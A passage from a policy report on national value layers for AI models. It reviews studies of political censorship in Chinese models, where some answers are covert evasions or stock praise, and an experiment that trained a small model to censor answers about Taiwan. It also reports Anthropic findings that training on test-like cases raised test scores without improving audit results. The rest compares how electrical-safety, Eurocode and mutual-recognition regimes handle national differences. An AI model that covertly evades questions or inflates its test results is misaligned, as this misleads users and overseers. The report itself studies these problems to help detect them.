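*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* asked DeepSeek Chat ten questions about Taiwan in both Chinese and English. The model passed five in Chinese and one in English. The author, Ju-Chun Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, suggests that this gap reflects deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners, but ten questions are too few to support that. Ko reports the gap as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.046, but the test is unreliable for such small numbers, and an exact version gives 0.125. The stronger result is that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max failed all ten questions in both languages.

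How a model withholds information can also change with the language. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models evaded 23% of the political requests in Chinese and 2% in English without openly refusing, for example by pointing the user to official channels. On the R1dacted prompts, 97.3% of R1's censored English answers were stock praise of China's position, and 2.7% were refusals. A leakage test that counts only refusals would miss both the evasions and the stock praise.

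#### In downloaded and distilled models

People who download a model's weights don't get the hosted service's filters, but they do get any restriction trained into the weights, whatever country they are in, and it stays until somebody trains it out. A trained restriction also reaches the hosted service's users in every country, unless it is in an adapter that the operator attaches for one country only.

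DeepSeek seems to have used both filters and training. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked the hosted version of R1 about 646 subjects that Chinese authorities had censored. For 12 of them, the service returned an error or nothing, which suggests a filter. For another 72, the model discussed the subject in its visible reasoning but used none of the key terms in its final answer. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's restrictions remained when people ran the downloaded model themselves, which bypasses any filter on DeepSeek's servers.

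The restrictions mostly disappeared in *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. DeepSeek released six models distilled from R1, which gave censored answers only 0.15% to 0.30% of the time on the same 10,030 prompts. A distilled model picks up a restriction only if its training examples show it. DeepSeek made these six by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, which probably included few political ones.

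Developers who started from the restricted weights of Chinese models struggled to remove the official narratives, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a Swedish government report from the Psychological Defence Agency. But the American company Perplexity retrained R1 with 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics, and Naseh and colleagues found no censored answers when they tested the result with their own prompts. A small country's ministry that adopts a foreign model might not have the staff to do the same, or know which topics to look for.

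None of these studies runs the most direct test of leakage, which would be to switch one country's layer on and off and compare the answers that users in other countries receive.

### Side effects of narrow training

Naseh and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to adding a national layer. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan, then tested it on 200 new questions about Taiwan.

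It takes very little training to make a model follow one country's position on a territory. With 30 added examples, the model gave censored answers to 191 of the 200 questions. With ten, it did so for 82% of them, or 98.5% if all ten examples used the same refusal sentence.

As the researchers added more Taiwan examples to the training, the model also censored more answers on other topics that are sensitive in China. On questions about biology, chemistry and physics, it more often answered without reasoning first, though its answers were not necessarily wrong. Its scores on standard mathematics and science tests barely fell, so a developer who checked only those would have concluded that the layer had done no damage.

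Something similar may have happened in R1 itself. According to CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, researchers found party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism as well as politics. Without a version of R1 that never had the political training, nobody can say whether that training was the cause.

Anthropic has reported the opposite problem, where training does not spread far enough. Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test, which improved the models' scores on that test but not their results in separate audits.

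Both problems could affect a model trained to express a national outlook. If a developer trains it on a ministry's published questions, it may pass the official test but return to its old outlook when a student rewords a question. The same training may also change its answers on subjects the ministry never mentioned. Testers need questions the developer has not seen to detect the first problem, and questions unrelated to the ministry's list to detect the second.

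Nobody seems to have trained a broad national outlook into a widely used model and then measured all four effects. The Taiwan experiment covers one topic in one small model, and it taught stock answers rather than a set of values. A fuller test doesn't have to be expensive, because researchers could run the same questions through a model with and without an adapter like PLURAL's. Most of the work would be writing good questions and finding people in each country to judge the answers.

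## How the IEC handles national differences in electrical safety

Makers of electrical goods also face different requirements in different countries, but they rarely have to repeat every test for each country. A laboratory tests the product once against an international standard, then checks only the points on which each target country differs. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), based in Geneva, publishes these standards for products ranging from batteries to wind turbines. The IEC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 12,450 publications in its library and more than 23,000 experts.

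A country can adopt an IEC standard as its own, sometimes with changes. A change that the country declares is called a *national difference*. The IEC's certification system for electrical equipment, the IECEE, runs the *CB Scheme*, in which certification bodies (CBs) accept one another's test reports. A European organisation started the scheme, which became part of the IEC in 1985.

### One toaster, three countries

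Suppose a Turkish company makes a toaster and wants to sell it at home, in Australia and in South Korea. IECEE's *About the CB Scheme*, an account from about 2009, describes the steps:

1. The company applies to a certification body in the scheme, for example the Turkish one, and asks it to cover the Australian and South Korean differences as well.
2. A laboratory working for that body tests a sample against the IEC standard. It fills in a standard report clause by clause, with photographs and circuit diagrams, and records the results for the two countries' differences in supplements.
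3. If the toaster passes, the Turkish body issues a CB test certificate, which tells the other bodies that the sample met the requirements.
4. The company sends the certificate, report and supplements to the Australian and South Korean bodies. They may ask for a toaster to check that it is the one the laboratory tested, but they normally do no further testing. The scheme encourages them to finish within 15 working days.
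5. Each body grants its own national mark.

The Turkish body can test for the South Korean differences only if it has the right equipment and expertise. If it doesn't, the company has to get those tests done elsewhere.

The bodies have reasons to trust each other's reports. Before a body or laboratory can join, experts from existing members visit it and assess its work. Laboratories take part in programmes that check whether their results are consistent. A joint committee also publishes decisions on how to interpret unclear requirements, and all bodies and laboratories must follow these decisions.

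The scheme has grown substantially since the United States joined in 1992. NEMA's *IECEE CB Scheme*, a page from the American association of electrical manufacturers, reports 15,893 certificates for 1999, 740% more than in 1992, which implies a 1992 total of about 1,900. In 2025, according to the IEC, the scheme's 95 certification bodies in 54 member countries issued 134,387 certificates. *The CB Scheme statistics for 2025 now available*, by the Norwegian certification body Nemko, puts the growth over 2024 at 7.4%.

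These figures show that manufacturers find the scheme useful, but not whether countries' requirements are converging. A company may want a certificate because the requirements still differ.

### Which differences countries may declare

The IECEE lets a member keep national differences if it declares them openly and its standards are "reasonably harmonized" with the IEC's. Declarations can also cover laws and licensing rules that apply to the product. IECEE's *Downloads* page lists a standard template for national differences and another for *group differences*, which several countries share. The European group has 34 countries, so a manufacturer can look up their shared differences in one set, though individual countries may have others.

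Those 34 countries belong to CENELEC, the European standards organisation for electrical technology, which is much stricter than the IEC. When CENELEC approves a European standard, its members must adopt it as an identical national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This usually applies even to members that voted against the standard. Members have two main ways to record an exception.

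#### Special national conditions

The first is a *special national condition*. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the rules that CENELEC shares with its sister organisation CEN, defines this as a "national characteristic or practice that cannot be changed even over a long ...". Its examples are climate and the way a country's electrical supply is earthed.

CENELEC's *Special National Conditions (SNC)* describes a case from EN 50122-1, a standard that protects people from electric shock on railways. The United Kingdom has its own requirements for the clearance between public areas and live equipment because space on its railways is tight. Meeting the normal requirement would have meant altering "a large number of civil engineering structures, at a very high cost". Britain could physically rebuild those structures, so CENELEC evidently accepts that high cost can make a change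 impossible in practice.

#### A-deviations

The second is an *A-deviation*, which a country needs when its law conflicts with the standard. Officially, it is a "modification of, addition to or deletion from the content" of a European standard, made because of national regulations that the CENELEC member cannot alter for the time being. The member is a standards body, and only a parliament, ministry or court can change the law.

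EN 60950-1, a former European safety standard for computers and office equipment, had an A-deviation for Sweden, where the law banned switches containing mercury. A manufacturer reading it would learn that a product could meet all the standard's general requirements and still be illegal to sell in Sweden.

CENELEC's *A-deviations*, guidance dated June 2026, explains how a member obtains an A-deviation. The member must give the title and date of the national law and identify the clauses of the standard that conflict with it. The technical committee checks whether the conflict is real, using evidence that must be "fully documented", "convincing" and "verifiable". It may not assess or challenge the law. If the conflict is real, the committee first tries to redraft the standard to avoid it. If that fails, the committee lists the country, the law and the affected clauses in an annex.

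An A-deviation can cover every requirement in a standard, for example when one country bans the product. The other countries can then finish the standard without waiting for that country to lift its ban.

EU law limits the effect of A-deviations. Based on a 1980 court judgment, the European Commission considers that compliance with A-deviations is not mandatory where a standard falls under EU legislation. A member state should then admit products that meet the standard, unless it uses the safeguard procedure in that legislation. Railways have a stricter system, in which members may not request an A-deviation for national rules under the EU's rail directive. The EU's railway agency instead examines the rules themselves and publishes which ones it has accepted or rejected.

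### What keeps differences from multiplying

Declaring a difference in Europe takes some effort, which probably discourages trivial requests. A member has to justify each A-deviation separately, and should do so while the committee is still drafting, when the conflict is easiest to remove. Under the CEN-CENELEC rules, a member that cannot implement a decision because of national law must also do "everything in its power" to bring about the necessary changes.

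CENELEC also tries to prevent differences, with a procedure named after Vilamoura, the Portuguese resort where its members agreed on the principle in 1988. CENELEC's *The Vilamoura notification procedure for new national work* (2016) requires members to announce a planned national standard before drafting it. The other members have two months to say whether they want to work on it together, and the relevant European committee then has a month to say whether it can take on the work.

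| Response | What happens |
|---|---|
| The European committee can take on the work | The work becomes European, and standstill applies once CENELEC's Technical Board approves the project |
| The committee can't, but at least four other countries want to take part | CENELEC sets up a European task force, and standstill applies from the end of the consultation |
| The committee can't, and fewer than four other countries want to take part | The country may write its own standard, and interested countries may attend the meetings |

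*Standstill* means members must not do anything that could undermine the planned European standard. In particular, they may not publish a new or revised national standard that contradicts it or adds requirements within its scope. Standstill continues after the European standard appears, until CENELEC withdraws that standard or the Technical Board lifts the obligation.

A member that wants an exception can ask the Technical Board, which has to decide within five months. If a member finds an urgent safety or health problem, it must propose an amendment to the European standard, and CENELEC has four months to deal with it. A problem found in one country can therefore lead to a correction for all 34 countries instead of another national difference.

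CENELEC (2025) reported to the European Commission that its members still apply the Vilamoura procedure, and that no member objected in 2024 to having a subject in its national programme considered at European level. The January 2026 edition of the internal regulations keeps the standstill rules. EU law requires standstill only where a harmonised standard (one the Commission has requested to support EU legislation) exists or is in preparation, but CENELEC's own policy also covers its other standards.

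CENELEC reviews its standards every five years and asks committees to check with the country concerned whether each national exception (A-deviation) is still valid. If the law has changed, CENELEC updates the standard. The Technical Board monitors the number of A-deviations by country and by law, but CENELEC's guidance gives no totals, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the system is reducing them.

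### Weaknesses of the CB Scheme

The IECEE publishes the national differences its members declare but doesn't vouch for them. Its web page *IEC 60691:2002/AMD1:2006* covers an edition of the standard on thermal links, which cut off the current when an appliance overheats. In a disclaimer there, the IECEE takes no position on the "accuracy or validity" of the declared differences and recommends checking with the country concerned. The page lists two differences, a Canadian one last modified in 2010 and a South Korean one last modified in 2016. A reader can't tell whether the requirements have stayed the same since then or the entries are out of date.

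Outsiders can see that these differences exist but not what they require. According to IECEE's *Frequently asked questions*, only members have access to the details, and everyone else should ask their national certification body. That is easy for a large manufacturer but an obstacle for a small company, a journalist or a consumer group that wants to compare countries.

A CB certificate also doesn't oblige a state to admit the product. The IECEE stresses that recognition is between certification bodies, not countries. In the EU, most electrical products need the CE marking, which is usually the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets all applicable European laws. A CB certificate can support part of that declaration but can't replace it.

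Recognition between certification bodies also has to be enforced. Under rules from IECEE (2025), an active member country must have a way to recognise certificates for at least three standards, a low minimum for a scheme that covers 23 categories of equipment and services. The member must declare any national law that prevents recognition and report every three years that its country still follows the rules. Any other member can demand evidence. A country that falls short of the minimum loses its vote. Nemko reports that the IECEE's 2025 annual meeting discussed a survey to check whether members recognise each other's certificates in practice.

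### What carries over to AI

The biggest potential saving is in testing. In the earlier example of forty countries and six model updates a year, testing every combination fully would take 240 full tests. Under an arrangement like the CB Scheme, laboratories would run six full tests of the common core and 240 short checks of the national layers. If a short check took a twentieth of the effort of a full test, the total work would equal 18 full tests.

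This works for toasters because fitting an Australian plug doesn't change how hot the casing gets. A national layer for an AI model may be harder to separate. In the Taiwan experiment, the training also made the model censor more answers on other subjects. A laboratory would therefore have to repeat some of the common tests with each layer switched on, especially if the layer changed the model's weights.

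A manufacturer of blood-pressure modules asked why it could no longer get CB Scheme certificates for them. The IECEE replied that a module is incomplete and can't meet all the requirements without the medical device around it. A shared model is similarly incomplete, because its behaviour depends on the system prompt and guardrails that a business customer adds. The scheme does certify some power supplies for medical equipment separately, but if the assessment leaves out risk management, the certificate must state this. A certificate for a shared model could likewise list the prompts, filters and national layers that the laboratory did not test.

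Frequent updates are harder to deal with. The IECEE treats a product's certification as valid for as long as the product stays the same, even after a new edition of the standard comes out. A toaster may stay the same for years, but developers replace AI models within months. A laboratory would have to work much faster to certify a model before it was replaced.

The A-deviation procedure is probably the most useful part to copy. A country that wanted an exception for AI would have to name the law, its date and the common requirement it contradicts. India could do this for its map act. Vietnam could name its AI law but would struggle to show which requirement conflicts with the undefined "Vietnamese cultural values". An official's private request to a developer would not qualify, because the country would have no legal ground to cite. The exceptions should be public, unlike the details of the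 IECEE's national differences, so that users can learn what their model leaves out. Laws that forbid companies to reveal government demands would still prevent complete disclosure.

Notification could also help, since developers would hear about a planned requirement before it took effect. But standstill would be difficult to reproduce. It binds standards bodies that have agreed to accept majority decisions, and in Europe a regulation supports it. It does not stop a parliament from passing a law, and many value requirements on AI come from parliaments and governments, over which no worldwide organisation has comparable authority.

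Electrical safety is also much easier to agree on than national values. Two competent laboratories that measure the temperature of the same toaster should get nearly the same result, and every government wants to prevent burns. But evaluators can disagree about whether a model's answer harms the national image, and governments can disagree about whether that should matter.

Most of the electrical exceptions, such as Sweden's ban on mercury switches and Britain's railway clearances, are also compatible with the standard's purpose of protecting people. A value requirement may contradict the standard's purpose. In December 2025 the IEC, ISO and the International Telecommunication Union issued the Seoul Statement, which commits them to AI standards that recognise the universality of human rights and help prevent regulatory fragmentation. If a country required models to deny the persecution of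 a minority, its exception would conflict with the commitment to human rights, but refusing it could add to fragmentation. A committee following CENELEC's procedure could check that the law existed and publish the conflict, but it would have no authority to reject the exception.

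## How the Eurocodes confine national choice to set parameters

The committees that write the Eurocodes, Europe's standards for structural design, decide in advance which points each country may settle for itself, and no country may change the rest. An A-deviation, by contrast, starts from a national law that conflicts with a common standard.

Engineers use the Eurocodes to calculate whether a building or bridge is strong and stable enough. CEN, CENELEC's sister organisation, had published the whole first generation by 2007. Its ten standards, in 58 parts, cover loads, foundations, earthquakes and materials such as concrete, steel and timber.

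Under the Eurocodes, European states agreed to share methods of calculation, so that a Portuguese firm can design a bridge in Poland without learning a new system, but each state kept the right to decide how safe its structures must be. A point that a Eurocode expressly leaves to each country is called a *nationally determined parameter* (NDP), and each country states its choices in a *national annex*. Just over half of the parameters have a *recommended value*, which serves as the default.

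### What a national annex may contain

The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Companion Document EN 1992-1-1* (2007), a British guide to the concrete standard, explains how a Eurocode becomes a national standard. The national standards body publishes the full text unaltered, and may add a title page and foreword before it and an annex after it.

The annex may decide only the points that a note in the Eurocode explicitly leaves open, as BSI's *Eurocodes from European ambition to the next generation of structural standards* puts it (BSI is the British standards body). The Joint Research Centre's *Nationally Determined Parameters*, from the European Commission's science service (JRC), lists four kinds of decision:

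- choosing between values or classes that the Eurocode offers
- giving a value where the Eurocode has only a symbol
- supplying data about the country, such as a snow map
- choosing between alternative procedures

A committee may also use the annex to say whether engineers should apply the optional guidance at the back of a Eurocode, and to refer them to extra guidance that does not contradict the text. It cannot use the annex to rewrite a formula. If national rules let a designer depart from the Eurocode, nobody may describe the result as a design according to the Eurocodes.

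Designers use the parameters of the country where the structure stands, wherever the client or engineer comes from. A Danish firm that designs a school in Slovakia, for example, uses Slovak values.

A non-binding Commission recommendation from 2003 asks EU states to use the recommended values unless "geographical, geological or climatic conditions or specific levels of protection" require different ones. The last of these grounds is very broad, because a state can defend almost any cautious choice as a level of protection.

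### One column under different annexes

The strength of concrete shows how a parameter works. Engineers do not rely on the full strength that concrete reaches in a test. They calculate a lower *design strength*:

f_cd = α_cc × f_ck / γ_C

Here f_ck is the strength of the concrete in a standard test, and γ_C is a safety factor. The coefficient α_cc allows for long-term loading and unfavourable ways of applying the load. The Eurocode for buildings recommends 1.5 for γ_C and 1.0 for α_cc, but each country may change both.

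For concrete with a test strength of 30 megapascals (MPa), the recommended values give 1.0 × 30 / 1.5 = 20 MPa. A country that sets α_cc at 0.85 gets 17 MPa. Fine Software's *Standard Values of Coefficients*, a table from an engineering software company, shows which countries chose which values.

| Country | α_cc | γ_C | Design strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia, Slovakia | 1.0 | 1.5 | 20.0 MPa |
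| Poland | 1.0 | 1.4 | 21.4 MPa |
| Italy, Norway, United Kingdom | 0.85 | 1.5 | 17.0 MPa |

The table relies on annexes from 2004 to 2010, so later amendments may have changed some of these values.

A short column 300 mm by 300 mm has a concrete cross-section of 90,000 square millimetres, ignoring its steel bars. One megapascal is one newton per square millimetre, so a Czech engineer may count on the concrete to carry 90,000 × 20 newtons, or 1,800 kilonewtons, the weight of about 180 tonnes. A British engineer may count on 1,530 kilonewtons. The British column would need sides of about 325 mm, and 18% more concrete, to carry the Czech load. The difference is smaller in a real column because the steel bars carry part of the load.

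Concrete behaves the same in Britain as elsewhere, but the committee kept the coefficient at 0.85 instead of moving to 1.0. According to the Department for Communities and Local Government, the move would have had the same effect on columns and beams as cutting the British safety factor from 1.5 to 1.275. The committee saw no clear justification for such a reduction. The 0.85 figure first appeared explicitly in international recommendations of 1970, and later documents redefined the coefficient several times but never changed the number.

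Comparing countries on a single parameter can also be misleading. In their calculations, engineers reduce the strength of materials and increase the loads, normally by 35% for the structure's own weight and by 50% for variable loads such as people and furniture. The British annex allows an alternative pair of load formulas, one of which increases the structure's own weight by only about 25%. Britain was therefore more cautious than the default about concrete but, for engineers who use the alternative, less cautious about the structure's own weight.

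### How often countries accept the defaults

The JRC keeps a database in which countries report their choices. *State of harmonised use of the Eurocodes* (Sousa, Dimova and colleagues, 2019) analyses the reports of 30 countries (the 28 then in the EU, plus Norway and Switzerland). It counts 1,506 parameters in the first generation of the Eurocodes, of which 839 have recommended values.

| What the Eurocodes leave open | Parameters | Share |
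|---|---|---|
| Numbers, alone or in tables | 566 | 38% |
| Procedures and choices between options | 502 | 33% |
| Whether to apply optional guidance | 249 | 17% |
| Other data, diagrams and further information | 189 | 13% |

By November 2018 the countries had reported 70.5% of the choices the JRC expected from them, and they had accepted the recommended value in 73.4% of the cases where there was one. *Eurocodes NDPs relevant to the climatic actions* (Sousa, Dimova and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly the same figures for 18 September 2023, with 71% reported and 73% accepted. No country in this group had added anything yet that year.

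Acceptance was slightly higher in 2014, at 75.1%. The decline does not prove that national choices diverged, because the mix of countries changed as more of them reported. Germany, for example, entered most of its choices in 2018. But the figures give no evidence that countries move towards the defaults after publishing their annexes.

Acceptance varied widely around the average from country to country. Lithuania accepted 94% of the recommended values it reported on, Slovenia 91% and Latvia 90%, compared with 53% for France and 47% for the United Kingdom. Acceptance also depends on the kind of choice. Countries accepted 82% of recommended single numbers but only 52% of recommended options from a list.

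An acceptance rate doesn't measure how far countries depart from the recommended values. A country that changes a coefficient from 1.0 to 0.98 counts the same as one that doubles it. At the extreme, Sousa and colleagues found a value in the earthquake standard 25 times higher than the recommended one. They also found several cases where one country had chosen a very different value and every other country had accepted the default.

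### Climate or habit

Countries accepted only 51% of the recommended values for snow loads, compared with 72% for wind and 70% for temperature, which are both close to the average for all parameters. Climate probably explains only part of the low figure for snow. The 51% excludes the snow maps themselves, because country-specific data of that kind have no recommended value. Countries mostly rejected coefficients and procedures for using the maps, and only some of those depend on the weather.

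By a rough calculation, climate loads account for only about a fifth of the overall divergence. The Eurocodes have 130 parameters related to snow, wind and temperature. If all of them had recommended values and countries reported on all parameters equally, an average country would, at the rates above, reject about 44 of those values, out of some 227 rejections in total. Geology, earthquakes and the effect of weather on materials would add something, but they are unlikely to explain most of the rest.

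Differences within one country are stronger evidence of habit. The United Kingdom accepted 9% of the recommended values for masonry and 77% of those for composite structures, which combine steel and concrete. Weather doesn't explain the gap, because it is the same for both. But Britain has a long tradition of designing in masonry, whereas Sousa and colleagues suggest that national traditions in composite design were not strongly established anywhere. They say the low overall acceptance rates in Denmark, France and the United Kingdom are "most probably" due to a wish to keep national design traditions.

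Some parameters are left to national choice only because the drafters could not agree. The Department for Communities and Local Government acknowledges that the concrete standard uses nationally determined parameters where no consensus was possible, for example in most of its rules on cracking and deflection. Leaving a parameter open lets a committee finish the standard, but each country then tends to write its existing practice into its national annex.

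Habit also shaped the common defaults. *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode: Basis of structural and geotechnical design’* (Formichi, 2025) describes calculations of optimised load factors, under which the factor for snow would rise from 1.5 to 2.35. The experts were reluctant to recommend such a large increase because they questioned the theory, existing buildings had given no urgent cause for concern, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching.

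### Whether the structures end up equally safe

Since parameters can offset one another, a better comparison looks at their combined effect. Engineers express this as a *reliability index*, β, which they convert into a nominal probability of failure:

P_f = Φ(−β)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a higher index means a safer structure. The central reference value in the Eurocodes is 3.8 for a design life of 50 years, which means about a 1 in 14,000 chance of failure. Each country may set its own target.

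In *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, Markova, Sousa and colleagues calculated the index for 20 countries. They assessed typical beams, columns, slabs, ties and walls in five materials, under the loads of homes, offices, schools, theatres, sports halls and shops. They took the parameters for 16 countries from the JRC database and those for the other four from the national annexes.

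The results matched the recommended indices for the most common uses but ranged widely across all cases. The probabilities below are for a 50-year period.

| Case | Index | Nominal chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia, composite slab in a church, theatre or cinema | 2.9 | 1 in 540 |
| Central reference value | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| United Kingdom, masonry wall in a sports facility | 6.8 | 1 in 190 billion |

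These odds are not literal, because the Eurocodes make no allowance for gross human error, which is far more likely than 1 in 190 billion. The two extremes also involve different materials, uses and load formulas, so the gap between them is not due only to differences between Latvia and Britain. A whole structure is normally more reliable than any one member, because other parts can take over some of the load.

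Some combinations still fell below the European targets. Markova and colleagues point to composite, steel and timber members in some places where people gather, such as theatres and concert halls, and recommend further analysis and recalibration.

Latvia, with the lowest result, accepted 90% of the recommended values, while the United Kingdom, with the highest, accepted fewer than half. Two extreme cases cannot establish a pattern, but they fit another of the study's findings, that the recommended values need further study, especially with the alternative pair of load formulas. A country can adopt the recommended values and still miss the target they are meant to achieve.

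### The second generation

In 2012 the European Commission asked CEN for a second generation of Eurocodes. One guiding principle was to reduce the number of nationally determined parameters. According to *Overview of the second-generation Eurocodes* (Denton, 2025), the second generation will have eleven standards in around 65 parts, of which 33 were available by June 2025. The rest were on schedule for March 2026.

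The two generations of Eurocodes overlap so that countries can write new annexes and engineers can learn the new rules. BSI's *UK National annex to Eurocode 2* (2026), which contains the British choices for the new concrete standard, came into effect on 31 March 2026. Ireland is waiting for the complete set and will adopt all the new Eurocodes by the end of March 2027, according to its standards body, NSAI (2026). The first generation ends everywhere on 30 March 2028.

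It is hard to tell whether the number of parameters has fallen, or by how much. *EN 1992 ‘Eurocode 2: Design of concrete structures’* (Pérez Caldentey, 2025) and, for steel, *The Second Generation Eurocodes* (Knobloch and Bours, 2025) both name a reduction as an aim. Standards Norway's *Next generation Eurocodes (second-generation)* lists it among the key changes. None of the three gives totals for the old and new versions.

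Many national choices remain. A national annex may still change the safety factors for steel in buildings, the load factors and the target level of reliability. The new clauses on sustainability and robustness (a structure's ability to survive unforeseen events without disproportionate damage) also allow national additions. The formula for the design strength of concrete now includes a factor for the brittleness of high-strength concrete, so the column calculation above uses the first-generation formula.

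A fall in the number of parameters would not necessarily mean that countries had converged. For 72 of the old parameters, every country that reported on them had accepted the recommended value. CEN could fix those values in the common text and cut the number of parameters with recommended values by 9% without changing building designs in those countries. Parameters on which countries disagree are harder to remove, and Sousa and colleagues caution that some should stay because they concern safety or local conditions.

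Denton, who chairs CEN's committee, reports that it has made more than 480 formal decisions in eleven years, over 98% of them unanimously. When members disagree, the committee records what they agree on, isolates the points in dispute and sets out options. Unanimity is probably easier to reach when a disputed point can become a national choice, so the figure does not show how many disagreements the members resolved.

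### Borrowing the method for AI

If a fixed list set out what each state could decide, an AI developer could prepare for those choices before releasing a model. The list might let each state choose which official map the model shows, from a few labelled options, while the surrounding facts stayed the same for every state. Testers could check every permitted option in advance. A government that wanted something else would have to ask for a new choice to be added in the next edition, and other governments could object.

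Defaults would help small countries most. A state that accepted them would get settings that others had already paid to develop and test, and would pay only for the ones it changed. The reliability study suggests testing all of a country's settings together, because two options that work well separately might combine to make a model refuse ordinary history questions.

The record of choices should be easier to consult than the JRC's database, which is restricted to groups such as the Commission, national authorities and standards bodies. An engineer can buy the relevant annex instead, but a student who asks a chatbot for a map will not buy a document to find out why it shows a particular border.

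In the Eurocodes, 62% of the parameters left to national choice are not numbers, but every parameter belongs to a method that the states have agreed on. A government that is cautious about concrete can change one coefficient, and everyone can calculate the result. No accepted formula includes "Vietnamese cultural values". Most value requirements would be choices between options, and European engineers accepted the default least often for parameters of that kind.

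An engineer can also satisfy all the countries in the table above at once by using more concrete, since a column with sides of 325 mm is strong enough under every annex listed. By contrast, no single map of Kashmir can satisfy both India and Pakistan.

Slowness is a problem here, as it is with CB certificates. The second generation of Eurocodes will have taken about sixteen years from the Commission's request to the withdrawal of the old texts. A list of the points left to national choice in AI would have to describe models' answers rather than the workings of any particular model, or it would be out of date before the first national annex appeared.

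A shared legal order also supported the Eurocodes. CEN's members, like CENELEC's, must adopt its standards, and EU law requires public authorities to accept designs that follow the Eurocodes. An engineer who proposes another method for a public contract has to show that it is technically equivalent. A country does not have to belong to the EU to take part. Britain has left and still publishes new annexes, and Serbia and Bosnia and Herzegovina have each reported about 97% of their choices to the JRC. But these countries joined or stayed in a system that already worked. Governments that disagree about what a model should say would have to accept a common text before they could agree which parts to leave open.

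## What mutual recognition agreements can and cannot settle

Countries that cannot agree on common rules can still agree to accept one another's tests or rules, which is called *mutual recognition*. In *recognition of tests*, the weaker form, country A accepts country B's tests of whether goods meet A's rules. In *recognition of rules*, A admits goods that meet B's rules, even where A's rules are different.

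Suppose country A requires stepladders to hold 150 kilograms, country B requires 130, and a factory in B makes one that holds 140. If the countries recognize each other's tests, a laboratory in B can test the ladder against A's rule. The ladder fails at 150 kilograms, so the factory can't sell it in A. The factory saves the cost of testing in A, but A's rule still applies. If the countries recognize each other's rules, shops in A may sell the ladder because it meets B's requirement.

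The difference between recognizing another country's tests and recognizing its rules is even larger for AI models. If India recognized Pakistan's tests, it would accept a Pakistani laboratory's report on whether a model shows India's official map, but if it recognized Pakistan's rules, it would admit a model that shows Pakistan's official map.

### The EU-US agreement of 1998

Under the CB Scheme, certification bodies recognise each other's tests, but governments can also commit to mutual recognition by treaty. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the European Community and the United States came into force on 1 December 1998 and covered six sectors, each with its own annex. Such treaties normally leave each side's rules unchanged. The one between the European Community and Canada, for example, does not entail "mutual acceptance of standards or technical regulations".

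The six annexes had very different fates.

| Sector | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Came into use |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb each other) | Came into use |
| Recreational craft | Came into use |
| Electrical safety | The EU suspended its obligations in 2003 |
| Manufacture of medicines | Stalled after 2001; the two sides revived it in 2017 and completed recognition in 2019 |
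| Medical devices | Never got past its transition period |

A joint committee listed the bodies whose assessments each side would accept for telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility, according to the US trade representative's page *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*. Much of the work in these sectors is measurement. An American laboratory can measure a device's radio interference and compare it with the European limit without agreeing with Europe's reasons for that limit.

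#### Why the electrical safety annex failed

The electrical safety annex failed, even though electrical safety also involves a lot of measurement. The annex required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, to rely on European authorities to inspect test laboratories in Europe.

In its *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003), the Council of the European Union blamed the United States for the failure. It accused the US of not following the agreed procedures for recognising European laboratories and of failing to maintain the legal powers OSHA needed to rely on European inspections. It said that European manufacturers had therefore lost the market access the annex promised, and that "numerous consultations" had not solved the problem.

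This is only one side's account, but OSHA's later conduct is consistent with it. Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system* reports that OSHA rejected an EU request to explore adopting the European system, in which manufacturers declare their own products safe and authorities check them after they go on sale. OSHA kept its requirement that a recognised laboratory test and certify electrical devices before employers use them.

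The two sides also had unequal reasons to make the annex work. It probably offered American manufacturers little, because they could already sell most electrical goods in Europe based on their own declarations. European manufacturers had much more to gain. The gap remained two decades later, when *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, from the think tank ECIPE, proposed adding machinery and electrical equipment to the 1998 agreement.

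#### How the medicines annex revived

The medicines annex covers inspections of medicine factories, but each side still decides which medicines to approve. According to the European Commission's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs) and Key Elements* (2004), inspectors apply the exporting side's manufacturing rules plus any specific requirements in the medicine's authorisation. Each side must therefore trust the other's manufacturing rules as well as its inspectors, which is more than recognition of tests usually requires.

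The original annex made recognition depend on *equivalence*, which the European Community and United States defined as having regulatory systems that covered a list of criteria and "a demonstrated pattern of consistent performance". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was supposed to assess the European authorities during a three-year transition period ending on 30 November 2001. The Commission was still asking for an assessment programme in March 2003, and in October 2004 it reported "little activity" since the transition.

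By then the EU's medicines arrangements with Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Canada and Japan were operating. Those for human medicines with Australia and New Zealand had started on 1 January 1999. Several careful regulators evidently found European factory inspections good enough, so the subject alone is unlikely to explain the delay with the United States.

A 2012 US law let the FDA rely on foreign inspectors it found capable. In the revised annex, the European Union and United States kept different terms for their assessments, "equivalence" for the EU and "capability" for the FDA. The capability standard seems to have shifted the FDA's attention from whole regulatory systems to whether an authority can inspect factories well enough.

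Both sides also wanted to stop duplicating inspections. The European Medicines Agency's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017) describes the benefit as better use of inspectors' expertise and time. The European Commission confirmed the FDA's competence in June 2017, and the revised annex took effect on 1 November with eight European countries.

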